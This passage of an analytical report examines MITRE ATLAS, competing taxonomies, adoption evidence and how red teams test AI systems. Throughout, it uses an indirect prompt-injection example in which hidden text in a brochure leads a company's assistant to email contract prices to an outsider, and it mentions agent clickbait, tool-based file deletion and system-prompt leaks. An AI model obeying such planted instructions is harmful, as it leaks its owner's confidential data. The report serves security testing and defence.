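MITRE also has competition from the US standards agency NIST, which released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on agents and uses the term "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". It is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute.

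The agency hopes the draft will help to establish "a common language", almost the same phrase MITRE uses for ATT&CK. But NIST organises attacks differently. It sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Applied to the brochure attack, those headings might give this description:

- The company has already put the assistant into use.
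- The attacker wants confidential information.
- The attacker can place text where the assistant will read it.
- The attacker needs little knowledge of the model's internals.

ATLAS describes the same attack as five steps. An investigator would find the steps more useful for working out what happened and which logs to check. A designer might prefer NIST's description, because it makes clear that keeping the model's internals secret won't prevent the attack. NIST doesn't criticise ATLAS in its announcement, and the two could coexist. Still, NIST's draft indexes attacks and agent attacks separately so that readers can refer to a specific attack, which gives analysts another set of references to choose from.

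Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, published in December 2025, is a more direct challenge. Cisco argues that ATLAS and NIST's earlier taxonomy each cover only part of the problem. Its framework classifies attacks on AI systems together with safety failures such as harmful output, which would suit a company with one team responsible for both. But a chatbot can give dangerous advice without being attacked, so there is good reason to leave such failures out of a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it gains from a broad definition of what customers need to protect.

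The complaint about coverage is stronger where it concerns attacks, but MITRE has been filling gaps there. Zenity lists two techniques in its account of the first ATLAS update of 2026. In AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), a web page lures an AI-controlled browser into clicking something or copying malicious code. In Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101), the attacker uses an agent's own tools to delete files. A critic using a 2025 copy of ATLAS could easily report a technique as missing when MITRE has since added it.

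Security companies also have their own lists. HiddenLayer developed a taxonomy of malicious prompts to separate the wording of a prompt from the attacker's purpose. The company points out that ATT&CK's tactics combine a phase of the attack with what the attacker wants. A prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character without rules could be used for purposes as different as extracting a password and making the chatbot insult customers.

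This is a reasonable criticism, although ATT&CK partly deals with it by listing some techniques under several tactics. HiddenLayer's classification is also more detailed than ATLAS, similar to CTID's "implementations". A red team could use HiddenLayer's classification to choose prompts and still report the result under an ATLAS number.

CrowdStrike promotes a prompt injection taxonomy alongside its product for detecting such attacks. The company has a seat on ATT&CK's advisory council and contributed to MITRE's Secure AI project, so it must have known about the alternatives. Its taxonomy may be more precise than MITRE's, but it means customers again have to translate between suppliers' terms.

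Mapping all these classifications to ATLAS would save much of that work, but some mappings would be poor because a list of prompts and a list of attack stages describe different things.

### A separate catalogue or a chapter of ATT&CK

One argument for a separate catalogue is that attacks on AI are different. Zenity, which sells security for agents, calls AI Agent Clickbait a new class of attack that "does not exist in traditional cybersecurity models". The mechanism is new, since a web page has to mislead a model. But the attack closely resembles the ClickFix tricks in the ClawHavoc campaign, and when a person falls for those, ATT&CK covers it under User Execution (T1204).

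Replacing the person with an agent changes the defence, because staff training won't help but limiting what the browser can run might. By ATT&CK's own tests, that is a good argument for a new entry, but it doesn't mean the entry has to be in another catalogue.

Evidence and speed are better reasons to keep ATLAS separate. Most of its entries have no recorded use by a real attacker, and adding them all to ATT&CK would weaken its connection to observed attacks. MITRE releases ATLAS monthly and ATT&CK twice a year, so it can correct ATLAS sooner. Companies that build AI products may need a description of a new weakness long before an intelligence analyst sees anyone exploit it.

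However, a company has one security team, and an intruder can use techniques from both catalogues in the same attack. Analysts already know ATT&CK, and their software already loads it. If one supplier tags an alert T1698 and another uses AML.T0051.001, a search for either identifier will miss alerts tagged with the other unless somebody has linked them. MITRE also has to maintain ATLAS's copies of ATT&CK's tactics, which had already fallen behind when it split Defense Evasion.

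MITRE's third option is to give AI its own matrix within ATT&CK, like those for mobile devices and industrial systems. Without the entries that apply only to ordinary enterprise systems, the July version of ATLAS would have 129 techniques and sub-techniques, about as many as the mobile matrix's 125.

The best arrangement is probably for ATLAS to add new techniques early and for MITRE to move them into an ATT&CK matrix once real attackers use them. Companies could still plan for attacks that only researchers have carried out, and ATT&CK would keep its standard of evidence. MITRE would have to keep the old ATLAS numbers as links so nobody has to relabel their rules.

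## Counting who uses ATLAS

How much relabelling such a move would cause depends on how many people use ATLAS numbers now, and there is no reliable count. A company that praises ATLAS on its website may never have attached one of the numbers to anything. Counting it together with a company whose product relies on ATLAS would give a large but useless total. It helps to separate four levels of adoption:

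| Level | Meaning | What would happen if MITRE withdrew ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | A document mentions or recommends ATLAS | A link would stop working |
| Mapped | Someone has attached ATLAS identifiers to a report, test or product | The labels would remain, but readers couldn't look them up |
| Built in | A product or process depends on ATLAS | Someone would have to change the product or process |
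| Required | A rule or contract obliges someone to use ATLAS | Someone would have to rewrite the rule or contract |

ATT&CK has clearly reached the third level. Elastic's software, for example, makes customers choose their labels from a recent version of the catalogue. ATT&CK also comes close to the fourth level. The European Central Bank tells the firms that plan test attacks on banks to use it, although a bank could probably meet the rules without it.

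The levels measure how much depends on ATLAS, not how much good it does. A team may read the catalogue carefully before designing a chatbot and leave no public trace of having used it. A vendor can also map a whole product to ATLAS without improving the product.

### Security vendors

Mindgard, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, is a clear example of a company with ATLAS in its product. In an announcement on an investor's website, Mindgard (2025) introduced MITRE ATLAS Adviser, a feature meant to standardise how red teams report their results, and said it had aligned its library of attacks with ATLAS. The library is mapped, since its attacks would work just as well under other names. The reporting feature is built in, because without ATLAS it would have no categories to report under. Mindgard lists six kinds of team that the feature is for, from responsible AI to penetration testing,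 but this list doesn't show how many customers have switched it on.

Other vendors mainly explain ATLAS. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to MITRE ATLAS* argues that organisations lack a shared framework for judging the risks of AI. A similar guide from Vectra AI tells security teams that they can use the matrix immediately. Such pages attract people searching for ATLAS, some of whom may be shopping for AI security, so a vendor has reason to publish one whether or not its products use ATLAS.

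Cisco knows ATLAS well but has still written its own framework. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls ATLAS "one of the most comprehensive efforts" to catalogue attacks on AI, then lists its gaps, including harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and the coordination of several agents. Cisco also objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. This seems to conflict with ATLAS's maturity labels, which show that most of its techniques have no recorded use by a real attacker. Cisco may be counting researchers' demonstrations as documented attacks, which would make the objection accurate but less damaging.

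| Company | What it has published | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard | A reporting feature and attack library based on ATLAS | Built in |
| Gray Swan | A map of its products' coverage | Mapped |
| Intrinsec | A threat report with ATLAS and ATT&CK identifiers | Mapped |
| Cisco | A discussion of ATLAS in the report on its own framework | Cited |
| CrowdStrike | An introduction to ATLAS | Cited |
| Vectra AI | A guide to ATLAS | Cited |

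These are minimum levels, because a vendor may use ATLAS inside a product without advertising it. Six companies are also far too few to show what share of the market maps anything to ATLAS. Still, it would make sense for specialists such as Mindgard and Gray Swan to be ahead of the large general vendors. The specialists' customers worry about attacks on AI in particular, whereas CrowdStrike's customers already have ATT&CK labels in their tools and would have to learn a second set.

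### The 16 companies in Secure AI

MITRE's best-known supporters are the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their work on Secure AI, the CTID project that helped to expand ATLAS:

| Type of company | Members |
|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Standard Chartered |
| Security companies | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
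| Technology, consulting and telecoms | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Sopra Steria, Verizon Business |
| Health care and industry | HCA Healthcare, Siemens |

Contributing to ATLAS doesn't put a company on any of the four levels, because a company can help write an entry without ever attaching the entry's number to anything of its own.

Cunningham and Dotter describe the members as at the forefront of AI adoption and research, which makes them good sources of new techniques but a poor sample of companies in general. The members also have ties to MITRE, since they take part through a MITRE research programme and four of them sit on ATT&CK's advisory council. Use by people with no tie to MITRE would be much stronger evidence of uptake.

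The five banks and HCA, which runs hospitals, are the most informative names on the list. They don't sell security products, so the most likely reason they spend staff time on ATLAS is that they expect to need it. That is a good sign for the catalogue's future, but it doesn't show that their security teams use it today.

### Red teams

Surveys about ATT&CK have covered hundreds of companies, but there seems to be no comparable survey of red teams about ATLAS. Most of the available material is advice on how red teams should work.

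*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends combining ATLAS and ATT&CK in a red-team exercise. The ATLAS steps might include planting a hidden prompt in the documents that a model searches, using a jailbreak to make an agent exceed its limits, and then getting the agent to misuse a tool that reaches a database. The ATT&CK steps around them include abusing stolen credentials, keeping access and exfiltrating data. The review calls this combination "a strong pattern", which in context means a good way to design an exercise, not a common one.

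Other advice gives ATLAS a smaller part. In *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, Cheah (2026), a member of a working group at the professional association ISACA, starts from four threat-modelling questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Cheah recommends ATLAS for the second question but adds that "taxonomy alone is insufficient". For example, Cheah thinks developers are unlikely ever to eliminate prompt injection and can offer only statistical assurance against it. A team can use an ATLAS number to identify an attack to consider, but not to estimate how often its own chatbot will resist that attack.

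Developers have used ATLAS in this way in at least one public case. OpenClaw's threat model contains nine ATLAS identifiers, so it counts as mapped. But OpenClaw gets an unusual amount of attention from security researchers, and it publishes documents that most companies would keep private.

That secrecy would bias any count based on published test results. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) tells companies to keep red-team reports under strict security because attackers could exploit their contents. Published reports will tend to come from vendors with something to advertise or from researchers who found flaws the developer has already fixed. A count based on job advertisements could be too high, because an employer may list every framework it has heard of.

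A survey could avoid both problems by asking red teams which ATLAS identifier they last put in a report, and when. Someone who had only heard of the catalogue would have no answer. The survey would also need to include red teams that don't specialise in AI, since surveying only specialists would overstate ATLAS's reach, much as surveys of threat intelligence staff probably do for ATT&CK.

### Governments

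Government guidance is easier to sort, because the exact words show how much weight ATLAS carries.

| Country | Document | Operative words | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Code of practice | Developers and operators "shall analyse threats" | Cited (as "MITRE") |
| UK | Guide to implementing the code | "For complete taxonomies, refer to" ATLAS and two others | Cited |
| Singapore | Guidelines on securing AI | "developed by referencing" ATLAS and other frameworks | Cited |
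| Japan | Red-teaming guide | ATLAS and two databases "can serve as valuable references" | Cited |
| Japan | Paper by staff of the AI Safety Institute | A table that matches types of attack to ATLAS identifiers | Mapped |

The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has the strongest wording, including the word "shall", but it is voluntary. Its principle on evaluating threats is followed by 12 sources, one of which is listed only as "MITRE". A company that follows the code fully has to analyse threats, but can do so with any catalogue or none.

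*Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers who want a full list of attacks to ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the AI Exchange run by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, and government officials reviewed each draft. The guide allows companies to meet the code in other ways, so it doesn't require anyone to use ATLAS.

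According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos also co-leads OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. A recommendation from someone who works on another list is slightly better evidence than one from a MITRE partner. The code may spread beyond Britain, because DSIT planned to submit it and the guide to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard. More companies would then see the reference to ATLAS, but that wouldn't show that they use it.

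Singapore published its guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists ATLAS among the frameworks consulted for them, along with British, American and OWASP documents. ATLAS therefore had some influence on the guidelines, but a company can follow them without using ATLAS. The companion guide points readers to the ATLAS database, but the agency's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* describes that guide as "not prescriptive". The OECD, which keeps a record of national AI policies, classes the guidelines themselves as "non-mandatory but strongly encouraged".

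The Japanese red-teaming guide recommends ATLAS for following trends in attacks that researchers knew before language models became widespread, such as fooling an image classifier. This understates what ATLAS now covers, because the guide dates from March 2025 and most of the agent techniques were added from September of that year onward.

The most detailed use by government staff is also Japanese. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) sort attacks on AI into eleven types and look for each type in ATLAS and in NIST's taxonomy. They found ATLAS identifiers for eight, but not for prompt stealing (working out the prompt behind a model's output), adversarial fine-tuning (extra training that undermines a model's safeguards) or Rowhammer (an attack that corrupts data in a computer's memory chips). NIST's taxonomy had codes for nine, but none for code injection, which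 ATLAS covers. MITRE has added many techniques since June 2025, so some of these gaps may have closed.

Kiribuchi and colleagues praise ATLAS for linking techniques to documented examples and complain that NIST describes some attacks more than once. Model poisoning, for example, has three codes. But they didn't adopt ATLAS's categories either. They wrote their own simpler list for readers without a background in AI security and used ATLAS as a cross-reference. This is probably a sensible way for a government institute to use ATLAS when it wants to explain attacks, but it gives readers one more list to translate.

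The US government has helped ATLAS less visibly than it helped ATT&CK, which CISA used in its alerts and explained in a guide. NIST maintains a rival set of codes for attacks on AI. An American analyst labeling an indirect prompt injection can now choose among AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS, T1698 in ATT&CK and NISTAML.015 in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy. The EU's binding AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning but leaves companies to decide how to classify those attacks.

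None of these documents requires anyone to use ATLAS. A private contract could, for example if a bank made a supplier report its test results under ATLAS numbers. The banks in Secure AI are well placed to write such a clause, but such contracts are rarely public.

### Stars, platforms and papers

Several indirect measures are easier to find than a survey, though each measures something other than use.

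MITRE publishes the ATLAS data on GitHub. On 31 March 2026 the repository had 121 stars, 26 forks (copies people make to change or build on a project) and six subscribers, according to Ecosyste.ms. These counts are very low for a project that had been on GitHub since December 2021, but people can use ATLAS without adding to them. A star is only a bookmark, and most security analysts would read ATLAS on its website. Software can also load the data file straight from a web link, according to the project's instructions, so a vendor can build a product on ATLAS without starring or forking the repository.

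A comparison with ATT&CK's stars would have the same weaknesses, with the added problem that MITRE spreads each catalogue's data over more than one repository. For example, the ATLAS data in STIX format is in a different repository from the one with 121 stars. Download figures would be a better guide, particularly if MITRE could separate downloads by people from those by automated programs.

MISP, a free platform on which organisations share information about attacks, also includes ATLAS techniques with their identifiers, so its users can attach an identifier such as AML.T0040 to an event as easily as an ATT&CK number. This removes an obstacle to using ATLAS, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it.

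One update to MISP's copy contains mistakes that suggest few people were checking it. The update lists the purchase of internet domains under Discovery, although attackers buy domains to prepare an attack, which ATLAS calls Resource Development. It also lists Malicious Package under Impact instead of Execution. Regular users who sorted techniques by tactic would probably have noticed, though MISP may have corrected the mistakes soon afterwards. The organisations that run MISP servers could settle the question by counting the shared events that carry an ATLAS label.

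Research papers that use MITRE ATLAS are hard to count because unrelated work shares the name. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) presents a method for finding images that fool a classifier. The paper calls the method ATLAS and describes it as an automated red-teaming framework, so a search for papers about ATLAS and red teaming would include it, even though it has nothing to do with MITRE.

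Searching for "AML.T", the start of every technique identifier, would remove false matches like this. It would find the paper by Kiribuchi and colleagues, but could miss one that names techniques only in words, as the systematic review does when it describes its recommended exercise. Even an accurate count would mainly show what researchers find convenient, since a doctoral student can label 50 attacks with ATLAS identifiers without any company changing how it works.

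Thoughtworks rated ATLAS "Assess" on 15 April 2026 and suggested using it for threat modelling alongside security control frameworks such as Google's SAIF. The rating is one consultancy's advice to its clients and doesn't measure how many of them use ATLAS. It does hint that use was limited, because a consultancy would have little reason to tell clients to look into something most of them had already adopted.

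### ATLAS and ATT&CK at five years old

MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015 and launched ATLAS in June 2021, so the fairest comparison is between ATT&CK in 2020 and ATLAS in 2026.

| | ATT&CK in 2020 | ATLAS in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | More than 80% of 325 large companies used it | No comparable figure |
| Vendors | 21 had let MITRE test their products against it in the 2019 round | A few map products or reports to it |
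| Governments | CISA commonly used it in alerts | Guidance in the UK, Japan and Singapore cites it |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 428 | 178 |

ATLAS is used much less than ATT&CK was at the same age. It has done best with governments, where guidance from three countries recommends or draws on it. But by 2020, CISA was using ATT&CK to describe real attacks in its alerts, which takes more work than listing a framework as further reading and is more useful to the people who receive the alerts.

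The survey row is the least certain, because McAfee had an interest in the 2020 result and "use" could mean very little. Even so, to match that result, a similar survey would have to find about 260 of 325 large companies using ATLAS, which would require a great deal of unseen use.

ATLAS also had advantages that ATT&CK lacked, including its early backers and ATT&CK's existing reputation. By 2026 the AI security market was also crowded, with specialists competing against large vendors such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. With so many companies writing about AI threats, ATLAS was bound to collect citations, so the same number of mentions is weaker evidence of use than it would have been for ATT&CK in 2020.

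But the same market has produced more rivals. A vendor that wanted to label attacks on AI in 2026 could choose from NIST's codes, OWASP's lists, Cisco's framework and, from October, ATT&CK itself. ATLAS has also had fewer real attacks to label. Anthropic's study of attackers who used Claude relied on ATT&CK, and Guru and colleagues shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. So readers of Verizon's report probably saw AI threats under ATT&CK's labels, even though Verizon's business division had helped develop ATLAS.

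The five-year comparison is also somewhat unfair to ATLAS because much of what companies now need from it is new. Companies have had a suitable vocabulary for protecting AI agents for little more than a year, whereas ATT&CK took about two and a half years to overtake other frameworks, by Brian Kime's dating. This would explain low use among companies with agents, but not among those that have run fraud detectors or image classifiers since 2021, because ATLAS has covered attacks on such systems from the start.

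## Whether ATLAS changes how AI systems are tested

A red team can use ATLAS before or after a test. Suppose a team attacks the AI assistant from the brochure example with its usual prompts, and one of them works. The team then looks up the attack and writes its ATLAS ID, AML.T0051.001, beside it in the report. The label helps readers compare the finding with others, but the team would have found the same weakness without ATLAS.

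Now suppose the team reads the matrix before it starts. It notices under Exfiltration that an attacker can send data out through an agent's own tools, which it hadn't planned to try. It sets up an outside email address and checks whether the assistant will send contract prices there. Here ATLAS has changed the test, and perhaps also what the company fixes afterwards.

ATLAS can be shown to influence testing only where testers use it to choose their tests. A finished report may not show this, because its ATLAS identifiers look the same if testers added them afterwards. Better evidence would be a plan based on ATLAS and written before the test, or a tool that selects attacks by ATLAS category. ATT&CK is used in both ways. The ECB's guidance asks for ATT&CK scenarios before a bank's red team starts work, and users of Atomic Red Team pick a test by its ATT&CK number.

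### Where red teams get their attacks

Some companies use ATLAS mainly for labelling, as in Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026). Immersive's *Visualize your AI threat defense coverage against MITRE ATLAS* (2026) introduces a heat map of the training exercises that a customer's staff have completed. A manager who noticed an empty square might ask for a new exercise, so labelling can affect which exercises a company chooses. That would change how the company trains its staff, but not necessarily how it tests its AI.

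The study of banned Claude accounts by Guru and colleagues is also an example of labelling, and it uses ATT&CK. If a laboratory gave an ATLAS technique as its reason for running a test in a system card, the report it publishes on a model's abilities and risks, that would be good evidence that ATLAS had influenced testing. Listing ATLAS identifiers beside the results would be much weaker evidence.

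Government guides give ATLAS a small role in preparing for tests. Japan's guide, for example, recommends ATLAS, which could give a red team ideas, but the team still decides what to try.

Researchers often start from lists other than ATLAS when they test AI systems. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* recommends building exercises from ATLAS and ATT&CK steps, but the test collections it found in red-teaming exercises were JailBench, HarmBench, CySecBench, SafetyBench and S-Eval. At least some of these have their own categories. S-Eval, for example, divides safety risks into eight dimensions and more than 100 narrower risks. A team that runs S-Eval is using tests that S-Eval's makers chose, even if the team adds ATLAS numbers to the results.

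*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) also compiles its own list of attacks, from the research literature and experts' advice. The owner of an AI system answers questions about it, such as how easily an attacker could alter its inputs and how much a wrong answer would matter. FRAME combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and ranks the attacks by risk. An ATLAS maturity label is less useful for this ranking because it shows whether an attack has worked somewhere, not whether it would work on the owner's system.

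The clearer examples of choosing from ATLAS are small. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), a SANS Technology Institute paper, tests a defence taken from ATLAS called generative AI guidelines, which are instructions that steer a model towards acceptable answers. Wilson's method automatically checks during development how well the guidelines resist prompt injection. The *MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner* project offers the catalogue to red teams as a "coverage baseline" for planning tests, but this doesn't show that anyone uses it this way.

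### Choosing tests by tactic

Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language-model applications, comes closest to putting ATLAS in charge of a test. A user can type "mitre:atlas" in the settings to run checks for the whole matrix, or name a single tactic. Promptfoo's guide, *MITRE ATLAS*, lists all 16 tactics and has checks for 15 of them. It spells out the checks for six:

| Tactic | The attacker's goal in ATLAS | What some of Promptfoo's checks look for |
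|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | Whether the chatbot reveals its hidden instructions or internal policies |
| Resource Development | Prepare prompts, accounts or servers for an attack | Whether the chatbot helps with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | Whether it falls for hidden prompts or runs an attacker's database commands |
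| AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack on a model, for example by training a copy | Whether the chatbot makes things up or exceeds its authority |
| Exfiltration | Take data out | Whether the chatbot leaks personal data or its hidden instructions |
| Impact | Disrupt the system or damage its owner | Whether it produces harmful content or impersonates a brand |

The Exfiltration checks fit their tactic well, but the Resource Development checks don't, because someone who asks a chatbot about illegal drugs isn't preparing to attack the chatbot. The AI Attack Staging row also fits poorly, since a chatbot can make things up without an attacker.

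The six lists contain 30 entries but only 24 different checks. The check for indirect prompt injection appears under three tactics, but not under Execution, where ATLAS puts the technique. Users can also run each check by name without mentioning ATLAS. So ATLAS only loosely influences the test a company runs when it chooses the ATLAS setting. The link would be closer if the company could choose a technique, such as AML.T0086 (sending data out through an agent's tools), and get a test written for it.

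AI Model Access is the tactic for which Promptfoo has no direct checks. Promptfoo keeps it in the ATLAS setting and marks it as a gap, which is better than assigning it an unrelated check. There may not be much to test anyway, since an ordinary account is often enough to gain access.

### MITRE's attack scripts

MITRE turns techniques into tests through adversary emulation, for which it built Caldera. According to MITRE's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform*, a security team builds a profile of an attacker and launches it in a network to find weaknesses. Caldera runs a small non-AI program, called an agent, on each test computer. A central server sends the agents a sequence of attack steps, and the defenders see which steps their products catch. They can then fix a detection rule and run exactly the same attack again, an advantage that ADMIN Magazine emphasises.

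MITRE first connected Caldera to ATLAS in early 2023 by releasing two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, according to a MITRE fact sheet. It developed Arsenal with Microsoft, as it announced at the time, and used Microsoft's Counterfit tool to attack models. Almanac arranges ATLAS techniques into sequences, according to MITRE's plugin documentation, *ARSENAL*.

The project description for MITRE's *Arsenal* lists ten attack steps from June 2023 and three attacker profiles. One profile, Tensormancer, searches a computer for the files of a model built with TensorFlow, a common machine learning toolkit, and then prepares an image for the model to classify. Another steals the model's files, and the third uses Counterfit to attack a model or service it has found. All three suit an intruder who has already reached a server. None of the ten steps is a prompt injection, so Arsenal would be little help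 in testing the sales assistant.

Arsenal doesn't seem to have attracted many users. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had 85 stars and eight forks on GitHub by November 2024. Caldera itself had 7,200 stars by August 2026. Ecosyste.ms also shows that MITRE didn't change Arsenal's code between August 2023 and November 2024, so the plugin would have missed most of the new attacks on chatbots.

MITRE's newer work starts with those attacks, in the chatbot scenarios that Cunningham and Dotter described in May 2026. MITRE wrote the supporting code as playbooks for Ansible, a tool that runs a written list of tasks on one or more computers. A playbook could set up the chatbot, connect it to a language model, send the attacker's text and save the answer. MITRE chose this format so that testers could switch models. A company would then be able to try the same attack on its current model and a possible replacement.

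MITRE planned to publish the code on the ATLAS GitHub site and to add it to Caldera through new plugins. CTID's list of blog posts showed no announcement of either by 4 December 2026, although MITRE could have put code on GitHub without a post. In August, none of the 17 standard plugins listed in MITRE's *Caldera* was for ATLAS, though one was for industrial systems and another was for running CTID's ATT&CK emulation plans.

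Caldera was also moving from MITRE to the Apache Software Foundation. It entered the foundation's programme for new open-source projects on 19 December 2025, according to the foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. The foundation's *Caldera* (2026), a collection of progress reports, shows that in April one of the project's mentors suggested Apache might consider dropping it because Caldera's team wouldn't use the mailing lists. By June the code had moved to Apache, but the team hadn't yet made a release there. The move may also have delayed the ATLAS plugins, but that is a guess. In the long run it could help, since outsiders may be more willing to write plugins for a tool that MITRE doesn't control.

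### Why one attempt isn't enough

The PowerShell command from the accountant's break-in will normally do the same thing each time a red team runs it on the same computer. But a language model usually generates each word partly at random, so the same prompt can work once and fail the next time.

In the brochure attack, several things have to go wrong. Suppose the assistant obeys the hidden instructions half the time. When it obeys, it finds the right prices 80% of the time, and when it finds them, it emails them out half the time:

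0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

The whole attack therefore succeeds in 20% of attempts. A red team that tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail and reporting that the assistant is safe. If the attempts are independent, the chance that every one of them fails is:

chance of missing the weakness = (1 − success rate)^(number of attempts)

For ten attempts, this is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Rarer attacks need far more:

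| Success rate of the attack | Chance that one attempt misses it | Chance that ten attempts miss it | Attempts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |

A company can't ignore the last row, because an attacker gets many attempts too. If the attacker sent the brochure to 1,000 companies that use the same assistant, an attack with a 1% success rate would work on about ten of them.

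Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. An attack that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. A report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the result, since "0 out of 300" is much stronger evidence than "0 out of 10".

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. If the tester keeps trying in one conversation, an early refusal may make later refusals more likely. Some systems always choose the model's most probable next word, so repeating a prompt may produce the same answer every time. In that case, the tester learns more by changing the wording.

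The systematic review similarly warns that the attack success rate, the usual measure in this field, describes one session and may not be reproducible. It suggests running the test several times to get an approximate figure. The prompts also have to suit the product. A banking chatbot could score well on general prompts unrelated to banking and still give a customer's balance to a stranger.

Testers also have to decide which attempts succeeded. That is easy in the brochure attack, because they can check whether the prices arrived at the outside address. Deciding whether an answer was harmful is harder, and testers often use another language model as the judge. Suppose an attack works 20 times in 100, and the judge misses five of those successes but counts four failures as successes. The reported rate is 19%, which is close to the true 20% only because the errors nearly cancel out.

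### Changing models and missing logs

When a company rents a model over the internet, the provider may update the model, its filters or its hidden instructions without telling the company. Suppose the sales assistant's failure rate falls from 20% to 5% in the month after the company adds a new safeguard. The safeguard may have worked, or the provider may have changed the model. The company can find out by testing the assistant many times with the safeguard and many times without it, all on the same day. A downloaded model avoids this problem because the file stays the same until somebody replaces it.

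Emulation should also show whether the defenders would notice an attack. There is broad agreement on what to record on ordinary computers, such as the start of a program, but no standard for AI assistants that everyone has adopted. One product may save only the user's question and the final answer, while another also saves each document the assistant read and each tool it used. In the brochure attack, an investigator with only the question and answer would see only that an employee asked for a summary and got a good one.

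MITRE still had this work to do in February 2026. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) listed finding data sources and detections for attacks on AI among CTID's tasks for the year. CTID also promised tools for emulating attacks and simulated environments to run them in. These tasks depend on each other. A script can show, without any logs, that the prices left the company, but testers can't use it to compare how well two products detected the theft unless both products record the relevant steps.

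### A public comparison of AI products

CTID's 2026 plan mentions no equivalent of ATT&CK Evaluations for AI products. No one else has published a well-known comparison based on ATLAS either, although smaller tests may exist.

Other kinds of comparison are already possible. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested AI models for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, using 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks. The leading model with downloadable weights broke the test's rules 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading laboratory stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Differences that large could help a buyer, but the test measured only whether a model would help an attacker. A test built on the brochure attack would measure whether an outsider could turn a company's own assistant against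 it.

Several organisations could run such a test. MITRE has the catalogue and is writing the scripts, but it also works closely with companies whose products it would be judging. SE Labs' secrecy about the attack would be even more useful here, because a vendor could easily block the exact wording of a known prompt. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute wouldn't need fees from vendors. The banks that helped expand ATLAS could also pay for a test of the assistants they are considering buying.

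The tester would have to choose between a fixed script and a fair imitation of an attacker. Giving every product the same prompts makes the results easy to compare, but an attacker would change the wording after a failure. Gibson and colleagues, whose method for image classifiers shares only its name with MITRE ATLAS, argue that testing against a fixed collection of known attacks isn't enough. The systematic review describes a similar result for language models, where ASTRAL, a tool that generates new tests, found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed collections did. A sensible compromise would be to test every product with the same ATLAS techniques, attacker's goal and number of attempts, but with newly written prompts.

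With too few attempts, one assistant could look safer than another by chance. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time on each of two assistants, and the tester tries it ten times on each. The number of successes will differ by two or more about 39% of the time, so one vendor could advertise a lead that was only luck. With 300 attempts on each, the measured rates would usually be within about six percentage points of each other.

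The test would also need to include ordinary tasks, such as summarising harmless brochures. The attack would never work on an assistant that refused to read any document from outside the company, but nobody would buy that assistant. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure for the same reason.

A small vendor with a well-protected assistant would gain the most from taking part, because it could show buyers test results, which are better evidence than its own advertising. A large vendor with millions of users has more to lose. Some attacks on its assistant would probably succeed, and journalists could report that strangers can steal data from it one time in 20. Many vendors also build their assistants on another company's model, so they could get a bad score for a weakness they can't fix themselves.

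Given the departures from ATT&CK Evaluations, a voluntary AI test could struggle to attract the largest vendors. But a tester may not need vendors to volunteer, because anyone can buy a subscription to many AI assistants, fill a test account with fake contracts and send it a brochure, unless the vendor's terms forbid it. A bank choosing a supplier is in an even stronger position because it can make the test a condition of the contract.
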